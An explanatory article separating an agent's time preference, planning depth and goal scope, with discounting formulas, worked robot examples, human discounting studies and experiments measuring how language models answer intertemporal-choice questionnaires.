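# Time Preference, Planning Depth and Goal Scope: How to Tell Them Apart in People, AI Systems and AI-Risk Arguments

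## Time preference, planning depth and goal scope defined

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Writers in both fields call some agents "far-sighted" or "long-horizon", but these labels cover three different properties. An agent may care about late outcomes nearly as much as early ones, work through many steps before it acts, or have a goal that concerns a large part of the world. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

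A site manager runs the construction of a hospital, a ten-year project with several hundred stages, most of which can't start until others finish. She spends her own pay within a few days, on meals out and plants, although she knows she would have more to spend later if she saved some. The hospital is just a job to her, and the one thing she wants to see turn out well is the garden behind her house, which the plants are for. She plans deeply, she is impatient, and her goal covers a few hundred square metres.

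### The definitions

Time preference is how much less an agent values an outcome solely because it comes later. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economics and psychology of choices over time, use the term only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, such as doubt that it will arrive or the expectation that one's tastes will change. If the site manager spent her pay at once because she expected prices to double by spring, she would be discounting next year's money without any time preference.

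Early economists included something close to planning ability in their concept of time preference. In 1889, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk attributed impatience partly to a weak ability to imagine future wants, and in 1930 Irving Fisher listed foresight among its personal causes. Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model of 1937 combined all these factors into a single number, the discount rate. According to Frederick and colleagues, Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the model requires, but economists adopted the model anyway.

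Planning depth is how many successive actions and consequences an agent works through before it chooses. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025), a study of people with and without brain damage playing a board game, describes it as the number of moves a player plans into the future. The study's model of a player has a separate component for judging how good a position looks, so a player may plan many moves ahead but judge positions badly, or plan few moves ahead but judge positions well. Depth is counted in steps, while the distance in days or years is the plan's calendar reach, which can be long even when depth is very small. For example, a worker who signs a pension form takes one step with a reach of forty years.

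Goal scope means which times, places and things an agent's goal refers to, and whether anything could satisfy the goal completely. "Keep this garden in flower through August" refers to one place and one month, and nothing is left to do once August ends. "As many flowers as possible, everywhere, for ever" has no limit in time or place and can never be fully satisfied. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's temporal preference from its "temporal scope", the bounded interval over which it weighs results. That term covers only time, whereas goal scope also covers places and kinds of things. Scope also differs from footprint, the part of the world that the agent's actions alter. For example, a gardener who drains a river to water one flower bed has a large footprint but a narrow goal.

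A simple model gives each property its own place. Let time run in steps, and let the agent score each plan it could follow:

V(plan) = D(0)·u(x₀) + D(1)·u(x₁) + … + D(d)·u(x_d)

Here x₀, x₁ and so on are the states of the world that the plan would bring about at each step. The function u gives the value of a state, counting only what the agent's goal refers to. D(t) is the discount function, the weight the agent gives to an outcome at delay t, with D(0) = 1. The sum stops at d, the planning depth. The agent follows the plan with the highest V. Changing the agent's time preference means changing the shape of D, changing its planning depth means changing d, and changing its goal scope means changing what u counts.

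The model simplifies reality in at least two ways. Each step takes one unit of time, so planning depth equals how far ahead in time the agent plans. The agent also ignores everything after step d, whereas a real chess player roughly estimates the value of the position where calculation stops.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, the weight D(t) is γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Each further step multiplies the weight by γ, so at γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Economists usually write γ as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so a rate of 5 per cent a year gives a discount factor of about 0.952.

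Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a reward at delay t is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), and a larger k makes the weight fall faster. *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* lists both this formula and the exponential one among the widely cited models of choices such as $100 now against $200 in six months. In relative terms, the two formulas differ most at long delays. If an exponential and a hyperbolic agent both halve a reward's weight at 100 days, the exponential weight at 300 days is one eighth and the hyperbolic weight is one quarter. At 1,000 days, the weights are 1/1,024 and 1/11.

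An agent with a hyperbolic curve can also change its mind without learning anything new. With k = 0.2 per day, it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because 110/1.2 is about 92. If both payments are moved a year into the future, their weights are almost equal (1/74 and 1/74.2), so the agent prefers to wait the extra day for $110. When the year has passed, it takes the $100. An exponential agent never reverses its preference like this, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that researchers typically model people with hyperbolic functions. The exponential form is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

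### The effective horizon

An exponential agent with γ above zero gives every later outcome some weight, so researchers often summarise γ by an effective horizon, the distance beyond which little weight remains. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, places it where half the total weight still lies ahead, which is ln(½)/ln γ steps away. At γ = 0.99 that is about 69 steps, by which point the weight on a single outcome has also halved. A common alternative, 1/(1 − γ), gives 100 steps for the same agent. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lets the remaining share vary, and a share of 1 per cent gives 459 steps.

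The figure of 100 can also be read as an average lifetime. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a discount factor can represent a process that has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step, such as a robot that can break down. At γ = 0.99, the robot lasts 100 steps on average, and its designers may have no time preference.

All these numbers describe D(t), not how many steps an agent works through. An agent with γ = 0.99 might search three steps ahead or three hundred. Wording in the literature can obscure this. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 "can/will not plan farther than about 10-20 cycles ahead". If planning takes effort, it is fair to guess that the agent will not plan farther, but γ does not imply that it cannot. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, explains the effective horizon as how far the agent "can plan" while still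 taking in a given share of the available reward. *POMRL* (2022) derives an "optimal effective planning horizon" from a discount factor alone. That discount factor is not a preference, because the program plans with one γ while its designers judge the result by a higher one, and the best γ for planning rises as the program gathers more data about its surroundings.

An example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference between time preference and planning depth. One branch of a fork leads to rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on successive steps. Its discounted total is 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, peaks at 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and is about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. Agents with these three values of γ consider the same three steps and differ only in how they weight them. An agent with γ = 1 that looks only two steps ahead computes a total of 50 and incurs a loss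 it did not foresee. Goal scope can produce the same total, because an agent with γ = 1 that looks at all three steps also computes 50 if the loss falls on a neighbour outside its goal. The paper varies only γ across its forks, yet it attributes the change in the agent's choice to the "effective planning horizon".

Other researchers use "effective horizon" for something much closer to planning depth. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define it as roughly the number of steps an agent would need to look ahead to find the best next action, if it judged whatever came afterwards by random play. This makes the horizon a property of the task. They computed it for 155 test environments, most of them video games, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps and γ = 1 throughout. The formula 1/(1 − γ) has no finite value at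 γ = 1, but in about two-thirds of these environments an agent could act optimally by looking one step ahead and estimating the rest from random play.

Time preference and planning depth are related. Leike shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plans only as far as its effective horizon loses at most the small share of value it chose to neglect. Steep discounting therefore limits how far ahead it is worth planning. But we cannot infer from an agent's discounting how far ahead it actually plans, and a patient agent may still be a poor planner.

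*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) illustrates how discounting can completely hide a difference in foresight. It compares a program whose objective treats information as valuable in itself with one whose objective counts only reward, on tasks that call for several observations before a decision. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically. With less discounting, at γ = 0.99, the information-seeking program's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of choosing among uncertain gambles.

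It is less clear whether the properties go together in people. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, tested whether people who look ahead more also discount less. Their 168 participants chose between sums of money now and later, and did a two-stage task that measures whether someone uses a mental model of which choices lead where. They found no relationship in any of their 24 main analyses. This is limited evidence, because the task reaches only two choices ahead and Holton and colleagues found little sign of planning in it even among healthy participants. Solway and colleagues also cite experiments in which prompts to imagine the future made people more patient. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review, reports that questionnaire measures of future orientation are only modestly correlated with shallower discounting, which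 suggests that the two are not the same trait.

### The eight combinations

In the table, "patient" means that D(t) stays close to 1 for a long time.

| Time preference | Planning depth | Goal scope | A plausible agent | Hard to imagine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Deep | Wide | A health official who designs a staged programme against malaria in every country, for all later generations | No |
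| Patient | Deep | Narrow | A conservator who schedules a century of repairs to one cathedral | No |
| Patient | Shallow | Wide | A donor who pays a global charity by standing order and never works out what follows | No |
| Patient | Shallow | Narrow | A grandparent who puts money into one child's account every birthday | No |
| Impatient | Deep | Wide | A controller that balances a continent's electricity grid through long sequences of switching, with almost no weight on anything past the next few minutes | Yes |
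| Impatient | Deep | Narrow | The site manager with her garden | Yes, without an outside reason to plan |
| Impatient | Shallow | Wide | A person who feels for strangers everywhere and gives on impulse to the latest appeal | No |
| Impatient | Shallow | Narrow | A toddler who wants the biscuit on the table | No |

Agents can be patient but shallow because a habit or a rule of thumb can stand in for consequences they haven't worked out. The donor does not need to work out what the charity will do in 2050. Taken strictly, the model makes these agents look odd too, because they have no consequences beyond step d to weigh. Researchers also build such agents. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models two players exchanging money over ten rounds, fixes the discount factor at 1 and lets players look 0, 2 or 7 steps ahead.

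Agents that are impatient but plan deeply are harder to explain, since there seems little point in planning towards outcomes they barely care about. The steps may be so quick that many of them fit into the short period the agent cares about, as with the grid controller or a person playing speed chess. Or somebody may reward the planning itself straight away. The site manager doesn't need to value a hospital ten years off, because the firm pays her at the end of the month.

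Some arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous depend on the AI being patient, planning deeply and having a wide goal, but the evidence people offer for or against these arguments often concerns only one of the three properties. The researcher Katja Grace argues that AI goals may turn out to be as short-term as human goals seem to be, though "short-term" could refer to any of the three.

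## Telling the three apart from an agent's choices

A warehouse robot can either put 10 parcels on a shelf in room A now or follow a route that puts 20 parcels on a shelf in room B four steps later. Suppose its goal is to have parcels on shelves in either room, it discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, and it plans four steps ahead. It values the 20 parcels at 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 13.1, which is more than 10, so it follows the route.

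Three other robots take the 10 instead. One is impatient, with γ = 0.8, and values the 20 parcels at only 8.2. Another has γ = 0.9 but looks only three steps ahead, so it doesn't find the 20. The third has γ = 0.9 and looks four steps ahead, but its goal covers only room A, so it gives no value to parcels in room B. An observer who sees only that a robot took the 10 can't tell which of the three it is.

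### Three tests

The observer can find out by changing one feature of the choice at a time.

One test is to raise the payoff. If the route delivers 30 parcels, the impatient robot values them at 12.3 and takes the route. The shallow planner still doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the parcels, and the robot with the limited goal still gives them no value. Both would remain true with 3,000 parcels.

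Another test is to announce the payoff on a sign at the start that reads "20 parcels at step four". The shallow planner no longer has to search that far, so it values the route at 13.1 and sets off. The sign doesn't affect the other two, which already knew about the parcels.

The observer can also move the payoff so that the same route ends in room A. Only the robot whose goal is limited to room A then changes its choice.

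The table gives each robot's value for the route, to compare with 10.

| Robot | Original choice | Payoff raised to 30 | Payoff announced | Payoff moved to room A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, deep, goal covers both rooms | 13.1, follows route | 19.7, follows route | 13.1, follows route | 13.1, follows route |
| Impatient (γ = 0.8) | 8.2, takes 10 | **12.3, follows route** | 8.2, takes 10 | 8.2, takes 10 |
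| Shallow (three steps) | 0, takes 10 | 0, takes 10 | **13.1, follows route** | 0, takes 10 |
| Goal limited to room A | 0, takes 10 | 0, takes 10 | 0, takes 10 | **13.1, follows route** |

The raise has to be large enough, because impatience may still be the cause if a small raise has no effect. The impatient robot switches only when the route delivers more than 24.4 parcels, and a robot with γ = 0.7 would need more than 41.6.

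The announcement would not change the choice of a robot that gets all its values from its own search. For such a robot, the observer could replace the four actions with a single command that takes just as long to carry out. A planner that looks one action ahead could then find the payoff, and the delay would stay the same. Shortening the route to three steps would be a poor test because the impatient robot would value it at 10.2 and the shallow planner at 14.6, so both would switch.

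Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, have also found that they need to vary the situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about an agent's best behaviour does not reveal its reward function, a numerical statement of its goal. They prove that, for a class of agents that choose partly at random, an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

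*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tries to infer both discount factors and rewards from the behavior of several experts who share one reward function but discount differently. With enough experts, one of its two methods can identify both in theory, though in practice a wider range of answers fits the data. The paper leaves cases where the experts' rewards also differ to future work. An observer of the warehouse robots faces that harder problem, since one robot differs in its discounting and another in its goal.

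### Where the tests mislead

A robot may have more than one reason to take the 10. Suppose it has γ = 0.8 and looks only three steps ahead. If the payoff rises to 30, it can't see the extra parcels, and if it reads that the route delivers 20, it values them at 8.2. It follows the route only if the observer both raises the payoff and announces it. To catch such cases, the observer has to try the changes in combination, which makes eight versions of the choice.

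A limit on foresight is also easy to confuse with a limit on caring. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper about inferring people's goals from imperfect behaviour, models short-sightedness either as a lower γ or as a limit of h steps of calculation. It describes a person with the step limit as someone who "cares equally about rewards for a horizon h" and gives later rewards no weight. In the original choice, a robot that can't see past step three and a robot that sees further but gives later parcels no weight both take the 10, whatever the route yields. The sign distinguishes them because only the robot that hadn't seen the later parcels learns anything from it.

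A robot that gives no weight to anything more than three steps away also resembles one whose goal expires at step three, but an observer can tell them apart by waiting. At step two, parcels due at step four are only two steps away, so the first robot now gives them weight, while the second still ignores them.

### Position estimates in place of depth

A robot that looks three steps ahead can act like one that looks four steps ahead if it is good at estimating the value of the position it reaches at step three. Suppose it has learned from earlier trips that this position is worth 18, which is 20 parcels discounted by one step. Discounting 18 by three more steps gives 13.1, the same value a four-step search would give. The estimate doesn't need to be this accurate, because the robot will follow the route if it values the step-three position at anything above 13.7.

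A crude estimate of a position's value may not be enough. Suppose the last step is a fork, with 20 parcels on one side and none on the other. A robot that stops searching at the fork and assumes it will turn at random expects 10 parcels, so it values the position at 9 and the whole route at 6.6. It therefore takes the alternative of 10 parcels, although searching one step further would have shown it which way to turn.

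A far-sighted choice therefore doesn't prove that the agent searched far ahead. To check, the observer can change what lies beyond step three without changing how the position looks. If the route now delivers only 5 parcels, a robot that searches all four steps values it at 3.3 and takes the 10. The robot that relies on its old estimate still sets off, at least until it has learned from the smaller delivery.

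### Forecast noise that looks like impatience

A perfectly patient robot may also take the 10 if it can only roughly forecast what the route will deliver. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show that such an agent can behave exactly like a hyperbolic discounter. They call this "as-if discounting".

The agent starts with a general expectation about rewards of this kind, given by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_u². It then imagines the particular reward and gets a signal s = u + ε, where u is the reward's true value and ε is an error that averages zero. The key assumption is that distant rewards are harder to imagine, so the variance of the error is σ_ε²·t, which grows in proportion to the delay t.

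Under Bayes' rule, the best estimate of u is an average of μ and s, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The signal's share of the total weight is

D(t) = [1/(σ_ε²t)] / [1/σ_u² + 1/(σ_ε²t)] = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α = σ_ε²/σ_u² is the noise ratio, the forecast variance added at each step relative to the variance of the rewards themselves. The estimate is μ + D(t)·(s − μ). If μ is zero, as when gains and losses are equally common, this reduces to D(t)·s. The errors cancel on average, so the average estimate is D(t)·u. This is the hyperbolic formula from the previous section with α in place of k, even though the agent cares just as much about late outcomes as early ones.

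With a noise ratio of 0.3, D(4) is 1/2.2, or about 0.45, so the robot values the 20 parcels at 9.1 on average. The 10 parcels in front of it require no forecast, so it values them at the full 10 and tends to take them. It sometimes chooses the 20 because it imagines the route as better than it is. If the payoffs of such routes have a standard deviation of 10, it takes the 10 parcels about 57 per cent of the time, whereas the robot with γ = 0.8 always takes them.

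Raising the payoff to 30 lifts the average estimate to 13.6, and the robot usually follows the route. The observer would wrongly conclude that the robot was impatient. Gabaix and Laibson prove more generally that a researcher who assumes such agents discount, and fits a discount function to their choices, will recover D(t) exactly.

Risk can produce the same curve. Suppose rewards are lost at a constant rate that the agent doesn't know, and the agent considers high rates exponentially less likely than low ones. It then estimates the chance that a reward survives to delay t as 1/(1 + kt), where k is the rate it expects on average. *The anatomy of choice*, a paper that treats decisions as statistical inference, cites this result and warns that fitting a discount parameter to choices can't reveal which beliefs produced them.

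Announcing the reward on a sign the robot trusts would remove the noise from its forecast, so a noisy forecaster would respond to the announcement as well as to a raise. A truly impatient robot would respond only to the raise. This test is less useful with people, because in a typical experiment they already know that they will get, say, $20 in a month. They still have to forecast how much good the money will do them, and announcing the amount again doesn't help with that.

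The noisy forecaster also reverses its preferences. Offered 10 parcels after one step or 20 after five, it values them at 7.7 and 8.0 on average and tends to choose the 20. One step later, the average values are 10 and 9.1, and it tends to take the 10. The hyperbolic agent in the previous section reversed because its weights changed, whereas this robot reverses because its forecast of the nearer reward has become more accurate.

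The resemblance to impatience ends when μ is not zero, because estimates of distant rewards drift towards μ instead of zero. Suppose routes like this one usually deliver 15 parcels. The robot would value a route that delivers only 8 at about 11.8, and would tend to follow it rather than take 10 now. No amount of impatience could produce that choice. Gabaix and Laibson expect μ to be near zero in many real cases, partly because even a pleasant event has little net value once we subtract the value of what else we could have done with the time.

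In another version of the model, the noise comes from limited mental effort. The future value of a reward depends on N components, and working out n of them at a delay of t takes n × t mental steps. An agent limited to C mental steps can work out C/t components, so beyond short delays it responds to only C/(N·t) of the true value. With ten components and a limit of 16 mental steps, the robot works out four components of a reward four steps away, and on average it values the 20 parcels at 8. A limit on calculation can therefore produce choices that look like smooth discounting, rather than the sharp cut-off of the robot that stops at step three.

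Shortcuts can reduce as-if discounting, much as position estimates help a shallow planner. Gabaix and Laibson also consider an agent that uses a reward's current value to estimate its future value. If values change slowly, the estimate is accurate and the agent seems more patient. But the agent may give too much weight to how it feels today, like someone who shops for the week while hungry.

### Separating noise from time preference

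Gabaix and Laibson propose watching how an agent's discounting changes as it learns. An agent with a genuine time preference keeps it however well it understands the rewards, but a noisy forecaster discounts less as it gains experience or has more time to think. External risk is easier to identify, because researchers can measure it or ask people how likely they think they are to be paid. Experience can raise or lower that estimate, as when a merchant learns whether a customer is reliable.

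They also suggest looking at whether people want to restrict their own future choices. A person who learns that he always gives in to temptation may want to do this, for example by deleting a chess app he plays too much. A noisy forecaster has no reason to, since its later self will know more. An impatient agent with an exponential discount function has no reason to either, because its preferences never reverse. A lack of interest in commitment therefore doesn't show that an agent is patient.

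Some of the evidence Gabaix and Laibson cite is hard to explain with a fixed time preference. In experiments by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with similar timing. People also choose more patiently when they have to wait an hour before deciding how to divide work between now and later. Gabaix and Laibson accept that real time preference can exist alongside forecast noise. These findings don't show how much of ordinary discounting comes from each.

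Later tests of the idea have had mixed results. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) adds the assumption that people forecast larger rewards more carefully because more is at stake. The noise ratio is then inversely proportional to the reward, so if it is 0.3 for 20 parcels it is 0.2 for 30, and the robot values the 30 parcels at 16.7 instead of 13.6. This could explain why people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and it implies that choices between large sums should be less random. The model fitted existing data from 1,284 people better than several standard discounting models. In a new experiment with 221 people, a hyperbolic model that let discounting and randomness depend on the size of the reward fitted best, although two of the theory's more specific predictions held. *Cognitive Load and Discounting* (Chen, 2021), a student thesis,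 tested Gabaix and Laibson's model by giving people an extra mental load. People were more impatient about gains than about losses, and the load widened the gap, as the model predicted.

The most serious challenge to the forecasting explanation comes from an experiment in *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024). In it, 500 people valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments described in a roundabout way, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 per cent. The second task involves no waiting and has a correct answer, yet people's answers followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern. Their implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay, and by 4.8 points for each equivalent set of 12 shrinkings. Each person's answers also tended to be similar across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.34.

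Neither time preference nor the difficulty of imagining the future can explain the pattern in the task without delays. Enke and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of combining an amount with a long series of reductions, and they conclude that noise models such as Gabaix and Laibson's need reinterpretation. The same problem affects a model, described in the review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, that places the noise in people's perception of the delay.

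An earlier study used the same method with lotteries, and critics argued that its participants had misunderstood how they would be paid. Oprea replied that the critics had overestimated the confusion, and objected to their proposal to drop everyone who made even one mistake on a set of questions, which removed 75 per cent of the sample. A similar misunderstanding could affect the experiment on delays, because anyone who treated "shrunk 12 times" as a 12-month wait would give hyperbolic answers without miscalculating.

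Enke and colleagues' results are also consistent with genuine time preference. In a separate group, people who were confident in their answers still discounted delayed payments, but at a nearly constant rate. Errors may therefore explain the shape of the curve without explaining why people discount at all. People also became more patient about the same gap between two payments when both were moved four or six months further into the future. In the task without delays, the equivalent change had the opposite effect, which suggests that people have some special preference for immediate money, though a much smaller one than the hyperbolic curve implies.

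## Measuring how steeply people and language models discount the future

Researchers usually measure discounting by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later and finding the point at which they switch. Suppose a woman takes $61 today over $100 in 50 days, but waits for the $100 when the immediate offer falls to $59. To her, $100 in 50 days is worth about $60 now. Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum S today and a sum L after t days are equally good when S = L/(1 + kt), which rearranges to

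k = (L/S − 1)/t

Her k is (100/60 − 1)/50, or about 0.013 per day.

A single switch point can't show that the hyperbola is the right curve, since an exponential curve can also pass through $60 at 50 days. The two curves differ at longer delays, so researchers repeat the procedure at several delays and see which curve fits the switch points best.

### The Kirby questionnaire

In 1999, the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published a shorter method, a questionnaire of 27 choices between fixed sums. One item offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. Someone with a k of (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25, would value the two equally, so anyone who takes the $31 has a higher k. Someone with a k of 0.013 would value the delayed $85 at about $78 today and choose to wait.

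Other items narrow the range. A person with k = 0.006 would be indifferent between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, and a person with k = 0.016 would be indifferent between $54 today and $80 in 30 days. Someone who takes the $55 but waits for the $80 has a k between those values. People rarely answer all 27 items in a way that fits a single k, so the scorer tries a series of values and keeps the one that agrees with the most answers.

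Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that Kirby and colleagues found an average k of about 0.013 among people who did not use drugs and 0.025 among people dependent on heroin. At 0.013, $100 in a year is worth $17 today, which amounts to demanding 475 per cent interest. Both figures are extrapolations, because no delay in the questionnaire is much longer than six months.

### What else the answers measure

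A k of 0.013 measures time discounting, which can have many causes besides time preference. The table lists the main ones for choices about money.

| Other influence on the choice | How researchers deal with it |
|---|---|
| Doubt that the later payment will arrive | Delay both payments, send them by the same method, and ask people how sure they are of getting each |
| Risk that the person will have moved, died or stopped needing the money | Ask for the person's own estimate of the risk, or keep delays short |
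| Inflation | Subtract the inflation people expect, or offer goods instead of cash |
| Each extra dollar adding less than the one before | Measure this separately, often with lotteries, and correct for it |
| Access to loans and savings | Ask what interest people pay and earn, or offer food or chores, which they can't put in a bank |

Some of these influences are too small to explain a k of 0.013, which lowers the value of $100 in a year to about $17. Inflation of 5 per cent would lower it to about $95. Distrust alone could explain a discount that steep only if people believed they had a 17 per cent chance of getting the money.

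The diminishing value of money can make people seem to discount the future much more steeply than they do. Suppose a man is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year, which seems to imply a discount rate of 100 per cent a year. If the satisfaction he gets from a sum grows with its square root, the $200 gives him only 1.41 times as much satisfaction as the $100, so he discounts satisfaction at 41 per cent a year. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (2008), Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström measured Danish adults' attitudes to lotteries alongside their choices over time. Correcting for the diminishing value of money reduced their estimate of the annual discount rate from 25 per cent to 10 per cent.

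A more basic problem is that people can borrow and save. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, a 2020 review, Cohen, Ericson, Laibson and White point out that choices between dated payments directly measure the rate of return a person requires, which may differ from the rate at which they discount well-being. Someone with credit card debt at 20 per cent interest should take $100 now over $115 in a year, however patient she is, because paying off $100 of the debt now saves her $120 in a year. Someone with savings that earn 4 per cent should wait for the $115, even if he is very impatient, because he can spend $100 of his savings today and replace it later. If people used credit markets this carefully, their answers would depend on interest rates and we could learn nothing about their patience. They don't seem to, since few people face interest rates anywhere near 475 per cent, but we don't know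 how much of each answer reflects their finances.

The remedies can also remove part of what researchers want to measure. For example, delaying both payments by a week makes them equally trustworthy but hides any special preference for immediate payment.

### Whether people discount steeply

Estimates of human discount rates vary too widely for a single figure to represent them. Frederick and colleagues collected studies that estimated annual rates from minus 6 per cent to infinity, many of them high, and found no sign that the estimates were converging as methods improved.

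Part of the variation comes from the length of the delay. Under the hyperbola with k = 0.013, the average annual rate is 475 per cent over one year, 47 per cent over ten years and about 6 per cent over a hundred. All three rates come from the same curve, so calling someone's discounting "steep" without stating a delay conveys very little.

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022) reports a survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries, who chose between hypothetical sums in their own currencies. Americans chose first between $500 now and $550 in a year, and those who took the $500 were then offered larger delayed sums of $600 and $750. The familiar irregularities of human discounting, such as discounting small sums more than large ones, appeared at similar rates across the sample. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others, but choices varied with inequality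 and a country's wider financial circumstances. A preference for money now may therefore partly reflect where a person lives. The study can't confirm rates as high as those from Kirby's questionnaire, because $750 was the largest offer. A person with a k of 0.013 would refuse it, but so would anyone who wanted slightly more than 50 per cent interest.

House prices imply much lower discount rates. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel compared prices in Britain and Singapore, where buyers can own a home permanently or buy a lease for a fixed term, often 99 years or more. The difference in price is what buyers pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends. If r is the annual discount rate and g is the annual growth rate of rents, a lease of T years should sell for a fraction e^(−(r−g)T) less than permanent ownership. With r − g at 10 per cent, a 100-year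 lease on a £300,000 home would be only about £14 cheaper. Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leases sold for over 10 per cent less, or more than £30,000 on such a home, and concluded that buyers discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6 per cent a year.

At 2.6 per cent, $100 in a century is worth about $7.70 today, compared with 21 cents on the hyperbola with k = 0.013. House prices don't isolate personal patience either. A buyer who expects to sell in ten years may care about the distant future only because the next buyer will. But each buyer still has to expect someone later to pay for that distant future. The 2.6 per cent rate also includes compensation for risk, so the rate would probably be lower without it.

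People therefore discount steeply when researchers ask them directly about small sums over weeks or months. They don't do so in every decision, so anyone who argues from human short-sightedness needs to specify which decisions they mean.

### The same questions for language models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small Alibaba language models, and to a Gemini and a Claude model. They told the Qwen models to answer either as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances or as a heroin user in treatment. The table compares their scores with Kirby's human results and shows how much 100 received in a year is worth today at each k.

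| Respondent | k per day | Present worth of 100 in a year | Answers that agree with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | 0.013 | 17 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 52 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 63 | 93% |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 63 | 93% |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 10 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 40 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 52 | 89% |

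Every model had a discount rate below 0.005, the rate at which 100 received in a year is worth 35 now. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models' rates as three to eight times lower than those of human controls. The lower end of that range comes from comparing a model playing a heroin user with people who did not use drugs. When the models are compared with matching human groups, their rates are five to ten times lower.

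In a second test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept each immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between them. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. At the median, 100 in a year is worth 13 today, so the model, which had seemed patient in the same role earlier, now looked less patient than the human controls.

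When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it switched its choice on only 10 items. On the item that offers $31 today or $85 in a week, it still took the $31 when the later sum reached $620. Its stated reason was that having money immediately is useful. Playing a heroin user, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now in both cases.

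Qwen3-8B's results are harder to interpret. It had a switch point on only 8 of the 27 items, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switch point as a sign of extreme impatience. But its score of 0.0016 on the original questionnaire means it chose the later sum on at least 16 items. So on at least eight items, it chose the original later sum but has no recorded switch point. Impatience can't explain these unless a larger payment made the model less likely to wait. It may have been choosing to wait for almost any sum. When playing a heroin user and reasoning aloud, it did choose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, and described this as practice in controlling impulses.

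A respondent can also get a questionnaire score without doing any discounting. A model that always answered "later" would get the lowest possible k with perfect consistency, even if it ignored the sums and the delays.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait. If the sooner payment is immediate, a hyperbolic discounter switches between taking it and waiting when the premium equals k times the delay. On a graph of premium against delay, these switch points form a straight line with slope k.

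Most of the models showed no such pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the required premium fell as the delay grew, even though it was one of the models that got an apparently sensible k from Kirby's questionnaire. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose required premium rose with the delay, although the slope changed when the researchers turned its reasoning on or off. These were small and medium-sized open models, tested with delays of up to 180 days.

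### Wording, stakes and the choice of models

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) used much lower stakes in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a smaller amount sooner and 20 cents later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the first row where it would choose to wait. They then told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The inferred discount factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so a model that fully followed both instructions would shift by 0.33.

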